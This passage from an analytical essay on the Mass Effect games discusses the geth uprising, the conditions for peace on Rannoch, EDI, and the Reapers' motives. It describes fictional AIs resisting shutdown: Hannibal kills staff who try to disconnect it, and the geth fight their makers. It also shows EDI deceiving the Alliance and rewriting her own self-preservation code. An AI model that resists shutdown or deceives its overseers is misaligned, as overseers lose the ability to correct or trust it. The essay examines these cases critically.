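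A fair defence of the quarians starts from what they knew at the time. They had designed the geth to stay below the level of an AI, and the design had failed without anyone noticing, so they did not know what else the geth could do. They had built some of them for war. Geth grow more intelligent as their numbers increase, so every month of delay might make a shutdown harder. Shutting them down also looked like the smaller risk, because the quarians would lose a workforce if the geth were not conscious, but might lose everything if they left conscious, hostile geth running. The result of the war showed that the government was right about the size of that danger.

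Another argument for the quarians' attempt to shut down the geth doesn't depend on the geth having bad intentions. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described a householder with a gun who comes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may fire because he thinks the other is about to. Conscious geth would eventually have learned that Council law forbade minds like theirs. The quarians could expect them to fear a shutdown and consider attacking to prevent it, so waiting might only have let the geth strike first.

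Most of this defence counts equally against the strike. If the quarians didn't know what the network could do, they also didn't know that the shutdown would work, and a failed attack was the surest way to make the geth hostile. Schelling's householder has a better option if he can speak first. The geth had started a conversation, and no version of the story shows the government trying to continue it. The government could have asked what the geth wanted, or stopped adding units to the network while it found out. Neither course was safe, but each would have left other options open, including a later shutdown.

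The government also ignored the best evidence it had. The geth had worked for decades, and had asked about souls several times before, without rising up. Some of the quarians who objected had geth servants and had seen how they behaved every day, but the government responded to the objectors with martial law. It had some reason to be afraid but very little excuse for refusing to listen. The strike looks unreasonable even without hindsight, because it could succeed only if the geth were simple machines, yet it was justified only if they were dangerous minds.

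Some quarians came to see their exile as punishment for hubris. Most came to regard the uprising as a mistake, according to the Mass Effect Wiki. Quarians are reluctant to trust any VI or AI completely, but they are far more likely than other species to treat one as a living being.

### Monsters, workers and colonies

Thomas Faller's *We Are Legion* compares the geth with Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) and Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. Shelley's scientist makes a living creature, is horrified when it opens its eyes, and abandons it. The creature becomes a murderer only after people repeatedly reject it. The quarians also recoiled when their creation began to seem alive. But Frankenstein's creature wants revenge and pursues its maker's family and friends one by one, while the geth let their makers leave.

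Asimov's laws, which he set out in a 1942 story, forbid a robot to harm humans, require it to obey them, and allow it to protect itself, in that order of priority. A robot built on these laws would have obeyed the shutdown order, since obedience ranks above survival. The quarians' safeguard instead limited how much a geth could think, and once that limit failed, the known design included no rules for how a thinking geth should treat its makers. Asimov's laws might have prevented the war, but they would have made the geth a conscious people bound to die when ordered to.

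The geth's name, which means "servant of the people", is the plainest evidence for reading the war as a labour conflict. The quarians wanted cheap and efficient manual labour, and the trouble began when a worker questioned an overseer. The word "robot" also comes from a Czech term for forced labour. Karel Čapek introduced it in *R.U.R.* (1920), a play in which manufactured workers rise up and kill almost all of humanity. In *The Performance of Video Games* (2022), Kelly Aliano connects the geth with the idea of a robot revolution. The labour reading explains why the quarians expected a revolt, but it fits the geth less well because they never made a demand.

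In colonial readings, the roles of colonizer and colonized are harder to assign. The geth were servants who took their masters' country, and the quarians became a homeless people whom most of the galaxy despises. Vanessa Erat's *A (Dis)United Galaxy* (2019), a chapter on the games' non-human minorities, concentrates on the quarians. Erat draws on *Can the Subaltern Speak?*, an essay in which Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak asks whether people at the bottom of a colonial order can be heard on their own terms. Erat doubts that the quarians can. The third game seems to value them according to their usefulness to humanity, and Shepard intervenes to settle their war.

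Erat also compares the history of the quarians and the geth with the Arab–Israeli conflict, citing the quarians' self-inflicted diaspora and the later discovery that their memory of the past is not quite accurate. The comparison shows how much both sides' claims depend on memory, but it doesn't fit the cause of the exile, because neither people in the real conflict created the other. "Self-inflicted" is also unfair to the quarian citizens who opposed their government. They were silenced so thoroughly that their own descendants have forgotten them, and only geth records preserve what they did.

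Erat nevertheless thinks the conflict shows that games are unusually good at creating empathy with the vulnerable. The A.V. Club's *It's Time to Reckon with Mass Effect's Police State Heart* is more critical, arguing that the trilogy turns the suffering of marginalized groups, including the geth's claim to personhood, into abstract problems for Shepard to solve, so that liberation has to wait until the oppressors see their mistake. This fits the present-day plot, in which both peoples depend on an outsider's decision. It doesn't fit the Morning War, in which the geth won their independence without anyone's permission, three centuries before Shepard arrived.

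Other scholars see less of the colonial tradition in the games. Callahan accepts that critics have good reason to read them as supporting respect between cultures, though he thinks they leave out awkward parts of Canadian history. According to SFRA Review's *Bioware's Mass Effect* (2025), a review of Jerome Winter's book on the trilogy, Winter argues that the first three games avoid the old colonialist stories of discovery, which the reviewer thinks *Andromeda* revives. The Morning War partly supports Winter's argument, since the quarians' claim to own the geth ends in disaster for the quarians.

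## Two cases in which makers and machines coexist

In *Mass Effect 3*, the quarians' war to retake Rannoch can end with quarians and geth living there together. EDI, the AI on Shepard's ship, is a smaller example. She began as a military program that killed people and ends up living among humans without restraints.

### The second war for Rannoch

The quarians open the war by destroying the structure that was to house all geth programs, which leaves the surviving geth less intelligent. Legion asks Shepard to imagine that "for every one of your people lost on Earth, your own intelligence dimmed". In that state, the geth put survival first and accept both the Reapers' upgrade and the Reapers' control.

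Young (2016), in *Mass Effect Retrospective 44*, admired this explanation because it shows how alien geth thinking is and puts the blame for the alliance back on the quarians. He is mostly right about the blame, since the quarians both created the danger and impaired the geth's judgement in responding to it. But the geth knew what the Reapers do to other species, so their desperation explains the bargain but does not fully excuse it.

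The Reapers use Legion to broadcast their control signal from a geth dreadnought, until Shepard boards the ship and frees Legion. A second signal comes from a base on Rannoch, where the transmitter is itself a Reaper. Shepard points a targeting laser at it so that the quarian fleet can hit it from orbit. In some versions of the scene, the Reaper's last words are "Finish your war. We will be waiting."

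The Reaper's death frees the geth, but they also lose the upgrade, and the quarians begin to win. Han'Gerrel, the most aggressive quarian admiral, keeps firing. He had earlier shelled the dreadnought while Shepard was still inside. Legion has kept a copy of the Reaper code and wants to upload it to every geth, which would restore their strength and make each program a full mind. Tali fears what the geth will do with that strength while her people are shooting at them. She also has some reason to distrust Legion because, according to TV Tropes, it did not at first tell Shepard that it was carrying the code.

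### Three ways the war can end

If Shepard refuses the upload, Legion attacks, and Shepard has to kill it. The quarian fleet then destroys all the geth.

If Shepard allows the upload but can't stop the fleet, the geth recover and destroy the quarians. Tali throws herself off a cliff. The player can try to grab her, but the attempt always fails. If Tali died earlier or never joined Shepard, Admiral Shala'Raan is there instead and shoots herself.

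This second outcome is hard to reconcile with the idea that the geth only want to be left alone. In the Morning War they let the last quarian ships go. This time the quarians don't retreat. Self-defence explains why the geth return fire, but not why they destroy the entire Migrant Fleet and kill everyone aboard, including millions of people who didn't choose the war.

In the third outcome, Shepard persuades the quarians to cease fire by telling them that the geth don't want to fight, but are about to regain their full strength and will destroy the fleet if it keeps attacking. The upload finishes, and the geth do not shoot.

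Legion dies in all three. When there is peace, it has time to say goodbye to Tali, who tells it that the answer to the old geth question about having a soul is yes. Legion says that it knows, thanks her, and ends with the quarian phrase "Keelah se'lai". *By the Homeworld I Hope to See One Day*, a player's essay on Giant Bomb that takes its title from the phrase's meaning, says the death comes almost without explanation. Young more harshly attributes it to "lazy pathos", since Legion is only sending data and computers can copy data without losing the original.

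The game's explanation is that Legion must spread its own programs through the network. This could explain why Legion ends as a particular combination of programs, but not why it can't leave a copy behind, so Young's complaint seems fair.

### The conditions for peace

According to the Mass Effect Wiki, some requirements for peace are absolute. Tali and Legion must both be present, and Legion's substitute doesn't count, so nobody who starts with the third game can make peace. Shepard must also have completed the mission inside the geth servers, which hold the recordings of the Morning War, and must have a high reputation, a score that grows as the player completes missions and makes Paragon or Renegade choices. Guides measure the minimum reputation differently. The wiki lists four bars of the reputation meter, Matt Chard's *Complete Rannoch* lists 80% of the meter, and Game Rant lists a Paragon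 or Renegade score of at least 75%.

Shepard also needs at least five points out of seven on a hidden tally, whose values the wiki takes from the official Prima Games guide. The points come from four episodes:

- **The heretics.** In the second game, Shepard destroys or rewrites them. Only destroying them earns points.
- **Tali's trial.** Also in the second game, the quarians try Tali for sending active geth to the fleet. Her father was responsible and had been experimenting on them. Shepard earns points by saving her from exile without revealing the evidence against him.
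- **The argument.** Tali later pulls a gun on Legion aboard Shepard's ship. Shepard earns a point by getting both to back down without taking a side.
- **Admiral Koris.** In the third game, Koris crashes on Rannoch and wants Shepard to rescue his crew instead of him. Shepard earns one point for completing the mission and another for saving Koris.

The following two playthroughs differ in a single decision. Both players meet all the absolute requirements.

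| Episode | Points available | Playthrough that reaches peace | Playthrough that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heretics | 2 | 0 (rewrites them) | 0 (rewrites them) |
| Tali's trial | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Argument between Tali and Legion | 1 | 1 (reconciles them) | 0 (sides with Tali) |
| Completing the Koris mission | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Saving Koris | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **7** | **5** | **4** |

The player who sides with Tali can regain Legion's loyalty later in the second game, but not the lost point. Over Rannoch, the first player can rally the fleet or warn it, and either choice brings peace. The second player gets neither option and must let either the quarians or the geth die. Destroying the heretics would have raised the second player's total to six and made peace possible.

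The threshold seems to be the same in the 2021 remaster. A player named DocTheGamer said on EA's forum that Shepard still doesn't need to destroy the heretics.

### Why the quarians stop firing

Most of the points depend on whether the quarians will listen to Shepard. If Tali avoids exile, she can speak with an admiral's authority. If Koris lives, he backs Shepard's call for a ceasefire. According to TheGamer, settling the argument with Legion also turns Tali against the war. Shepard doesn't have to win the geth over in the same way, because they don't attack in any version where the quarians hold their fire.

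The heretics are the exception, since destroying them earns two points even though it harms geth. According to the Mass Effect Wiki, this is because the other geth found it harder to agree to join the Reapers without the heretics, and because a weaker geth force killed fewer quarians. The second reason suggests that peace is easier when the quarians have less to forgive.

Shepard earns several of these points through morally uncomfortable choices: killing the heretics, hiding evidence of experiments on geth, and rescuing an admiral while his crew die. These choices keep useful people in power or reduce the damage to the quarians, but they do little for justice. This is a fairly realistic picture of how leaders end wars, although BioWare may not have intended it.

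The quarians' problem is like one that the political scientist James Fearon described in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Two sides may fight even though a deal would suit both, because one is about to become stronger and can't commit to not using its strength later. The other side then has a reason to attack while it can. Gerrel is in this position during the upload. Shepard can't guarantee him anything about the geth, but can point out that his chance to win is nearly gone and that the geth have never pursued a quarian fleet that stopped fighting. The warning about the geth's strength may matter as much as the appeal to trust, since a ruthless Shepard can end the war with a threat.

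Some items on the list exist to reward people for playing all the games thoroughly, so the whole list shouldn't be read as a theory of peace. For example, Legion can die in the second game because Shepard didn't upgrade the ship's shields, and the geth and quarians then lose their chance of reconciliation.

### How many players made peace

BioWare published figures on this choice in 2013 and 2021. It released the first set in March 2013, during its panel at the games convention PAX East (Totilo, 2013). In that set, 37% of players saved the geth, 27% saved the quarians and 36% saved both (Petitte, *Mass Effect 3 by the numbers*). According to Kotaku Australia, the figures covered players who had finished the third game.

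The second set appeared on 27 July 2021 and covered the remastered trilogy. This time 80% made peace, 11% sided with the geth and 9% with the quarians, according to AIPT's *Almost all of you played a paragon Shepard in Mass Effect* (2021). Kotaku Australia gives 8% for the quarians. It also points out that BioWare didn't separate newcomers from repeat players or say whether it counted several playthroughs by one person.

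The share of players who made peace between the quarians and the geth more than doubled between the 2013 figures and those for the remaster, but this may not mean that players had come to want peace more. The 2013 figures included people who had bought only the third game and could not have made peace even if they wanted to. Buyers of the remaster had all three games and nine years of guides. They also did very well at the earlier steps, and 96% of them got Tali cleared at her trial.

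Among players who did take a side, the share choosing the geth hardly changed, from about 58% in 2013 to about 55% in 2021. The geth majority is striking because players had spent up to three games with Tali as a friend and most of the first game shooting geth. Young always sided with the geth when he had to choose, because he thought the quarians had been the aggressors for centuries and that affection for Tali was no reason to wipe out a species. Some players in both groups had probably tried for peace and missed a condition, so the figures don't show how many preferred a world without one of the two species.

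### Life after the ceasefire

If the war ends in peace, Tali later tells Shepard how the resettlement is going. The geth are setting up housing for the quarians, much faster than the quarians could. Some quarians have volunteered to let geth programs into their suits to imitate mild infections and train their immune systems. In time quarians may be able to live without the suits, though Tali doubts they will give them up, since the suits have become part of their culture.

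The quarian volunteers need a lot of trust to let the geth run software inside the suits that keep quarians alive, within weeks of a war in which each side nearly destroyed the other.

The geth had also looked after Rannoch while they had it to themselves. TV Tropes' *Heartwarming moments from Mass Effect 3* quotes the game's official site as saying that they repaired the planet's ecology, restored old structures and cultivated some farmland. Geth don't eat, so the farmland suggests that they expected the quarians back, or at least wanted to keep the planet fit for them. Players see little of this in the game. Young had hoped for a quarian city and found mostly scrubland, which he attributed to the budget.

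A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that the peace will last, since it is only weeks old when the trilogy ends. The Reapers threaten both peoples, and allies often fall out once they have beaten a common enemy, as the United States and the Soviet Union did after 1945. A famous outsider brought about the ceasefire with help from a few well-placed friends. The geth who keep the peace are running Reaper code, so they are not quite the geth the quarians made. Nobody knows how billions of new individuals will behave in a century.

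The geth's record before the war is the best reply. Young, in *Mass Effect Retrospective 49*, argues that they were always willing to make peace, left everyone else alone for hundreds of years, and turned hostile only when the Reapers arrived. During those centuries, the geth shared no enemy with the quarians and had no mediator or Reaper code. The Reapers also helped cause the fighting that the peace ended, so counting them only as a reason for the two sides to cooperate is misleading.

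Young overstates his case a little, given how many quarians died in the Morning War. Leaving people alone is also easier than living with them, so the geth's long isolation is little evidence of how they would handle a dispute over land or water with quarian neighbours. The sceptic is right that the peace might fail, but to show that it must, the sceptic would need a reason why makers and machines in particular can't settle such disputes. Apart from the Reaper code, everything on the list could apply equally to a peace between two organic peoples.

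The code is the hardest point to answer because every version of the peace includes its upload. Players never see whether the quarians would have respected geth who could not defend themselves. Gerrel's conduct suggests they would not. The upgraded geth can destroy the quarians at any time, but they choose to build them houses.

### EDI, from Luna to the Normandy

EDI's history begins in an optional mission in the first game. A VI at an Alliance training ground on Luna, Earth's moon, has stopped responding to shutdown commands, and an admiral asks Shepard to disable it. According to TV Tropes, it had taken over the base's drones and gun turrets and killed staff who tried to disconnect it. Shepard destroys its hardware in three bunkers while it responds with toxic gas, energy barriers and more drones. After the last piece fails, the terminals repeatedly display binary code that spells "HELP".

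The Alliance had called the program Hannibal. According to the Mass Effect Wiki, EDI more or less confirms in the second game that Hannibal came from an experiment in making AI that people could control. Like the geth, it became dangerous when its makers tried to turn it off, and its last message suggests that it was frightened, or at least wanted to continue. But it had no centuries of peaceful isolation to count in its favour, as the geth did. Anyone judging AIs by Hannibal would have had good reason to keep it switched off.

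Cerberus, the group that brought Shepard back to life, instead rebuilt it with technology salvaged from Sovereign. The result was EDI, whom Cerberus installed on Shepard's new ship, the Normandy, to supply information and defend the ship against electronic attack. Cerberus was careful this time, giving her access to only some of the ship's systems and blocking parts of her databases so that she could not discuss certain subjects. Joker, the ship's pilot, still distrusted her.

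Late in the second game, the Collectors board the Normandy and carry off most of the crew. Joker can save the ship only by giving EDI full control of it, and she flies it to safety. According to Gamicus, she keeps this control afterwards but is usually content to advise the people who fly and maintain the ship. Miranda Lawson, the senior Cerberus officer on board, is unhappy that EDI has full control. EDI answers, according to the Heroes Wiki, that she regards the crew as her friends and would not betray them.

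EDI is also more honest with Shepard once her restraints are removed. In *Mass Effect 2*, she begins to answer questions about Cerberus that the blocks had stopped her from answering, and says that it has about 150 agents and operators in three cells and an income of several billion credits a year. At least some of her restraints had therefore protected her owners' secrets without making the crew safer.

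EDI was under human control until Joker deliberately gave it up, whereas the geth won their freedom by force and had been independent for three centuries before the peace on Rannoch. Joker had no time to test her and no way to take control back if he was wrong to trust her. She could have killed everyone aboard, but she kept working with them, without a mediator or a fleet to deter her. She also lives with humans every day, while the quarians and the geth have only just started to share a planet.

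It is less clear why EDI turned out so differently from Hannibal. The crew treated her as a colleague, which may have changed her, or Cerberus may have designed her better. She was already helpful while restrained, which favours better design, though a captive AI would also have had reason to seem helpful. Her friendship with Joker grew after he freed her, which favours the explanation that the crew's treatment changed her. Both probably contributed, but one AI is too small a sample to separate their effects.

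In the third game, EDI deceives the Alliance by pretending to be a VI while its engineers refit the ship, since the law would have treated her as contraband. Later she tells Shepard that she is changing her own code on self-preservation, because she would risk her existence for Joker. *Transcriptions of in-game Mass Effect Trilogy Conversations* (2020), a fan's index of the games' dialogue, singles out this scene because EDI can rewrite her core code and the Reapers can't. This ability makes her more admirable but also harder to vouch for. An AI that can make itself more loyal could also make itself less loyal, so from then on the crew's safety depends on EDI continuing to want them safe.

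EDI eventually turns against Cerberus, which made her, and helps Shepard attack its headquarters. But Joker, a human who had also worked for Cerberus, turns against it too, and he flies the ship that takes them there.

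## How the Reapers harvest civilizations and the reasons they give

In most versions of the scene on Rannoch, the dying Reaper tells Shepard that organic life would be doomed without the harvest, but it doesn't explain what the danger is. The games show how the Reapers harvest civilizations long before revealing why, and BioWare's writers also considered at least one very different explanation.

### The trap that caught the Protheans

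The Reapers are vulnerable while they hibernate, so they do it in dark space, the almost starless region between galaxies, where they are unlikely to be found. On the Citadel they leave the keepers, insect-like creatures who maintain the station and help newcomers settle in. A species that finds a relay learns to build the same kind of engine, spreads along routes that the Reapers laid out, and eventually reaches the Citadel, which is huge, comfortable and apparently abandoned, making it an obvious capital.

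The borrowed technology may also protect the Reapers. In the *ME3 Codex*, some amateur strategists suggest ramming them with ships flying faster than light. But a ship's drive will not start if it detects something large in its path, and engineers find this safety feature nearly impossible to remove. Cynical analysts point out that people credited the Protheans with the feature, as they had with the relays.

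The trap worked almost perfectly on the Protheans, who dominated the galaxy 50,000 years before Shepard's time. The Reaper that had stayed behind signalled the Citadel, and the keepers opened the station's hidden relay to dark space. According to GameBanshee's *Ilos*, a guide to the level where Shepard learns this, the Reapers had been using the station as a foothold for millions of years. They struck the Prothean leadership first and seized records of where everyone lived. They also controlled the relays, so they could cut star systems off from one another and conquer them separately, though this still took centuries.

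The Reapers missed Ilos, a world with a secret research station, because their first attack destroyed all record of it. According to Giant Bomb, the staff went into stasis while a program named Vigil watched over them. As power ran short, Vigil shut down the pods of the less essential staff, and only twelve scientists were alive when the Reapers left. They were too few to rebuild their species, but they used an experimental relay, the Conduit, to reach the Citadel, where they altered its signal so that the keepers would ignore the next order to open it.

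When the keepers didn't respond, Sovereign had to open the relay from inside the station. A single Reaper could not survive a long fight with all the Citadel's fleets, so Sovereign needed Saren, who could get in through the Conduit. After Sovereign's defeat, the other Reapers set out for a relay at the galaxy's edge. In *Arrival*, a 2011 addition to the second game, Shepard destroys that relay with an asteroid, which kills about 305,000 people in the same system and delays the invasion by roughly six months.

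The Reapers come anyway and take Earth within hours. They fly straight from relay to relay, past two human fleets. No organic navy would risk this, because it would leave enemies across its supply lines.

### From the camps to a new Reaper

Harvesting every advanced species can take decades or centuries, mostly because the Reapers have to collect so much DNA. An entry from the third game in Codex Gamicus describes the procedure. The Reapers make husks by impaling people on spikes that fill them with cybernetics. These husks sort captives in camps, apparently by sensing their DNA. People who meet the standard go to processor ships. The rest become husks or indoctrinated slaves, and other captives stay docile when they see that slaves who obeyed have lived. Like slaughterhouses, the processors hide what lies ahead until the victims step into pods that tear them apart and dissolve them into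 a paste.

According to estimates in the same entry, more than 400 processors on Earth kill about 1.86 million people a day, or nearly 6.8 billion over ten years. With deaths from battle, disease and famine added, Earth is projected to be empty within a decade.

The Reapers use the paste to build new Reapers. Experts in the setting believe that one species in each cycle becomes a two-kilometre capital ship like Sovereign, the largest type, and that other species become 160-metre destroyers. According to the Mass Effect Wiki, a Reaper's core takes the form of the species used to make it, inside a standard shell that looks rather like a cuttlefish. The unfinished Reaper in the second game has a human skull, arms and ribcage. EDI concludes that tens of thousands of people have already gone into it.

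When no advanced civilization is left, the Reapers return to dark space. One Reaper corpse is about a billion years old, which is enough time for 20,000 cycles at one harvest every 50,000 years. The true number is probably lower, because the Reapers built the relays partly to shorten the wait between harvests.

### Indoctrination

In indoctrination, a Reaper or Reaper artifact reprograms an organic brain using electromagnetic fields, sound too low or too high to hear, and other signals the victim doesn't notice. According to the codex, these give the Reaper control over the limbic system, a part of the brain involved in emotion, and make the victim highly suggestible. Victims get headaches and hear buzzing, then feel watched and see ghostly presences, and finally hear voices. If the Reaper works fast, the victim's mind decays within days or weeks, but if it works slowly, the victim can remain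 a useful slave for months or years.

The *Mass Effect 2 Arrival DLC Transcript* shows several stages of one person's indoctrination. Amanda Kenson, the scientist who first planned to destroy the relay, keeps a Reaper artifact in her laboratory. In one log, she feels dread at her own plan, which is reasonable given how many people it would kill. In another, she argues that nobody knows what the Reapers want, and that life evidently went on after their earlier visits. The second point has some sense to it, and someone under no influence might make it. By the end she is distraught because she can no longer hear the whispers. Like the heretics' virus, indoctrination leaves its victims able to reason towards a conclusion that somebody else has chosen.

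Saren had been a Spectre for 24 years and knew the danger of indoctrination, and he set up a laboratory to study it. Blizzard Watch (2022) takes this as evidence that intelligent, tenacious people can resist, but it seems better evidence that they can't tell whether they are resisting. Saren tells Shepard that nobody can beat the Reapers and that organics may survive by making themselves useful. He sincerely thinks he is saving lives. Sovereign leaves him some judgement because it needs him competent. Near the end, Shepard can appeal to that judgement and persuade him to shoot himself. Sovereign then takes over his corpse to fight Shepard. When Shepard defeats the corpse, Sovereign's shields fail and the fleet destroys the Reaper.

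The Illusive Man, who leads Cerberus, wants to control the Reapers, whereas Saren wanted to serve them. In the novel *Retribution*, he implants a former operative with Reaper technology as an experiment. In the third game, Cerberus lures refugees to a false sanctuary and uses them to study how the Reapers command husks, and the Illusive Man takes Reaper implants himself. Blizzard Watch sees his obsession with Reaper technology in the second game as a sign of deepening indoctrination. That is hard to prove, because a ruthless man who wanted power for humanity might have been just as interested. There is less doubt by the end, when the Catalyst says that he could never have controlled the Reapers because they already controlled him.

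A Prothean VI tells Shepard that a faction of its makers also split their defence by trying to control the Reapers instead of destroying them, and that this faction turned out to be indoctrinated. Such people are more dangerous than obvious traitors because they offer their own side a plan, which some people may support without being indoctrinated.

Suspicion of Reaper control also does damage. When Udina, humanity's representative on the Council, attempts a coup with help from Cerberus, rumours spread that the Reapers control him. According to the codex, there is no direct evidence of this, and he was probably just desperate. Some players have even suspected that the Reapers control Shepard.

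Indoctrination can also backfire on the Reapers. On Palaven, the turian home world, when the Reapers open their ships to take in leaders for indoctrination, the resistance smuggles bombs aboard.

### What Sovereign offered the heretics

Indoctrination, as the codex describes it, acts on the limbic system. The geth don't have one, so indoctrination can't explain the heretics, the geth who followed Sovereign. The Reapers have viruses for machines that refuse to join them, but Sovereign didn't need one because it was already what the geth were trying to build, a single body for a vast number of minds. According to the Mass Effect Wiki, the heretics came to worship it.

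Sovereign's offer of a Reaper body to the heretic geth was probably worthless. According to the same wiki, the Reapers would eventually have harvested synthetics as well, since machines like the geth have no place in their long-term goals. Sovereign died before the heretics could find out whether it would keep its promise. The heretics are more responsible for what they did than Saren is, because Sovereign persuaded them without altering their minds, and most geth refused the offer.

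### Three games, three kinds of answer

Shepard first speaks to Sovereign in Saren's base on the planet Virmire. According to Giant Bomb, Sovereign makes clear that Shepard could never understand the Reapers or why they cause these extinctions. It does say that they impose order on the chaos of organic evolution, and it calls organic life an accident and claims that the Reapers have no beginning and no end. Karpyshyn has said the writers wanted a science fiction version of H. P. Lovecraft's elder gods. Lovecraft's gods are frightening partly because people cannot understand them, so a clear motive would have weakened the scene. Vigil doesn't know the Reapers' motive either.

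In the second game, Harbinger, the oldest Reaper, is their main voice and speaks through the Collectors. It tells Shepard that the Reapers are "your salvation through destruction", as TV Tropes quotes it. In a later trailer it says that organics will either "succumb and ascend" or be annihilated, so it distinguishes harvesting people from merely killing them. On seeing the half-built human Reaper, however, EDI guesses that this is how Reapers reproduce. They seem to have chosen humans for their genetic diversity and because humans defeated Sovereign. If EDI is right, the harvest benefits the Reapers, and Harbinger is using "ascend" as a euphemism for being turned into raw material.

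In the third game, the Catalyst claims that the harvests protect organic life, which synthetics would otherwise wipe out. The Reapers therefore remove the species advanced enough to build synthetics, store them in Reaper form, and leave younger species alone.

### The dark energy idea

The second game also contains a clue to an explanation that BioWare dropped. The quarians once settled the planet Haestrom to study its sun, which was at risk of becoming a red giant far too early. Tali goes there to investigate and suspects dark energy, the force that in this setting lets ships travel faster than light and lets some people, called biotics, move objects with their minds.

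Karpyshyn later described the idea in a radio interview. According to PC Gamer's *Mass Effect 3*, he said that only organics could have used dark energy, for "techno-science magic reasons" that the writers hadn't decided on. Using it would have hastened the end of the universe, so the Reapers wiped out each civilization that reached that stage. In another version, the universe was heading for collapse and only biotics could stop it. The Reapers would have kept starting civilizations over in search of a species that could prevent the collapse.

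An anonymous post on the Something Awful forums, credited to a source inside BioWare, presented a dark energy plot as the trilogy's lost ending. In that ending, Shepard would have chosen between destroying the Reapers and letting them process humanity in the hope that a human Reaper could find a solution. Some disappointed players believed that after Karpyshyn left, BioWare had discarded this ending and hastily written a worse one. Gameranx reports that Karpyshyn rejected this story and defended the published ending.

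Karpyshyn's comments suggest that dark energy was one idea among several. He called it "just sort of an idea", according to GameBanshee's *Drew Karpyshyn Interview, Part Two (Mass Effect Series)*. The Escapist reports two other ideas from the same interview. In one, Shepard was an alien and didn't know it. In the other, Shepard's essence passed into a machine and became a bridge between organic and synthetic life. In Push Square's *Former BioWare Writer Discusses Alternate Ending for the Mass Effect Trilogy* (2022), he describes an ending in which the heroes lure the Reapers into the relays and blow up the whole network, which would have explained how to beat the Reapers but not why they harvest civilizations.

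The writers took dark energy seriously enough to plant a clue about it, but BioWare never had a finished dark energy ending to discard. The idea also had a serious problem, because machines can produce dark energy as easily as organics can. According to the codex, the material in every starship's drive gives off a dark energy field when electricity passes through it. The Reapers would have been trying to save the universe from dark energy while leaving relays all over the galaxy from which each new species learned to use it. As it stands, the idea is no more coherent than the ending that supposedly replaced it, though BioWare might have found a way round the problem.

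### Whether the final reason fits the earlier games

The Catalyst's reason accounts fairly well for what the Reapers do. They spared early humans, although the Protheans had an observation post on Mars and the Reapers could easily have found Earth. Creatures that hated organic life would have killed early humans too, though creatures that harvested to reproduce would also have spared them to harvest later. Sovereign's talk of order and chaos returns in the speech on Rannoch, so the third game built on at least something in the first.

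The Catalyst's explanation is hard to reconcile with what the Reapers say. Sovereign claims that they have no beginning, but the Catalyst made them. It also claims that organics can't understand their purpose, but Shepard easily understands it when the Catalyst explains it in a few sentences. Sovereign may have been boasting, or may not have known its own origins. But it never suggests that it is protecting anyone, and it treats organic life with contempt, which is odd if it exists to save that life.

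Sovereign's use of the geth is a bigger problem for the Reapers' explanation. Sovereign recruited the first geth army to leave the Perseus Veil after the Morning War, and the Reapers later took control of the other geth during the fighting over Rannoch. If the purpose of the harvest is to keep synthetics from killing organics, the Reapers twice helped cause what they were meant to prevent. The best defence is that they planned to harvest both sides anyway and used whatever weapons were available. That would make their conduct consistent, but nothing in the first game suggests that Sovereign sees its geth followers as the kind of threat that made the harvest necessary.

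The writers most likely designed the Reapers to be frightening and settled on a motive later. PC Gamer's *One early idea for Mass Effect 3's ending involved a reaper god* reports that much of the third game's team didn't know during development how it would end. A motive added late can still be a good one, but to accept this one, players have to discount much of what Sovereign told them.

### What survives inside a Reaper

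The Catalyst's claim to preserve the species it harvests depends on what goes into a Reaper, which the games describe in two ways. The Mass Effect Wiki quotes a description of Reapers as "billions of organic minds, uploaded and conjoined within immortal machine bodies". The codex describes DNA and paste. DNA contains instructions for building a human body but none of a person's memories. If the Reapers keep only DNA, they preserve humanity's genes, but everyone they process is dead.

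The games never show a Reaper copying a person's mind before the pod dissolves them, so the only evidence for uploading is what characters say about it. Many people have no chance of being uploaded, because the Reapers destroy whole cities from orbit and turn the captives they reject into husks.

If the Reapers do copy minds, whether anyone survives harvesting depends on what a person is. The philosopher Eric Olson argues that each of us is a living human animal. On his view, the pods kill everybody, however good the copies are. John Locke held in the 17th century that a person continues wherever the consciousness of that person's past continues, whatever body or substance carries it. On his view, a harvested human could wake up inside a Reaper, much as a geth wakes up in a new platform.

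In Mass Effect, copying a mind doesn't always preserve the original. An AI's files produce a different personality when moved to a new blue box. Vigil carries the recorded personality of Ksad Ishan, the chief overseer on Ilos, but nobody in the game treats Ishan as alive.

Even if the Reapers copied each mind perfectly, they would still join the minds together afterwards. A scene in *Mass Effect 2* suggests what this might be like. Two Cerberus researchers are aboard a Reaper that has drifted, apparently dead, for 37 million years but still affects them. Each remembers being married to a woman named Katy, who once kicked a best man down the church steps. Neither can explain how they share the memory, and although it has survived in both of them, neither can tell from it which life is his.

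Derek Parfit considered a simpler case in *Personal Identity* (1971), in which two people fuse into one. The desires they shared would survive, while conflicting ones would weaken or cancel out. Parfit didn't think this had to be as bad as death. But with billions of people, nearly every trait that distinguished one person would conflict with someone else's. The result might be recognizably human in general character without continuing any particular person.

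When Sovereign tells Shepard that each Reaper is a nation, it claims to be both a single mind and a crowd of survivors. Another problem is that this conflicts with Putnam's condition about swarms, under which a creature with a mind can't be made of parts that have minds of their own.

A species can outlast all its members, so the Catalyst could reply that it promised to preserve species. But peoples survive this way by having children and changing what they inherit, while a Reaper sleeps for most of 50,000 years and then helps to kill the next set of civilizations. The Protheans whom the Reapers turned into Collectors have lost even more. Mordin, the salarian scientist in Shepard's crew, concludes from the evidence that whatever they once were is gone.

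In *Mass Effect 3*, Liara, an asari archaeologist who travels with Shepard, makes a record of the galaxy in case this cycle fails too. Whoever finds it can learn who these people were and how they fought, though it won't keep anyone alive. The Reapers have supposedly stored civilizations for up to a billion years, but no later species has learned anything from what they stored.

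## The Leviathans' machine and its order to preserve life

The Leviathans, an ancient species, built the Catalyst and ordered it to preserve life, and the harvest is how it carries out that order. The Catalyst talks about its makers in the Extended Cut, and a Leviathan gives its own account in *Leviathan*, the expansion that BioWare released in August 2012.

### The apex race

In *Leviathan*, Shepard searches for whatever once killed a Reaper, hoping to gain an ally. Along the way, Shepard meets several people whose minds are being controlled through strange artifacts. The search ends on the floor of an alien ocean, home to an enormous creature that looks like a Reaper because the Reapers are copies of its kind. It speaks inside Shepard's mind, using the image of a scientist Shepard knows.

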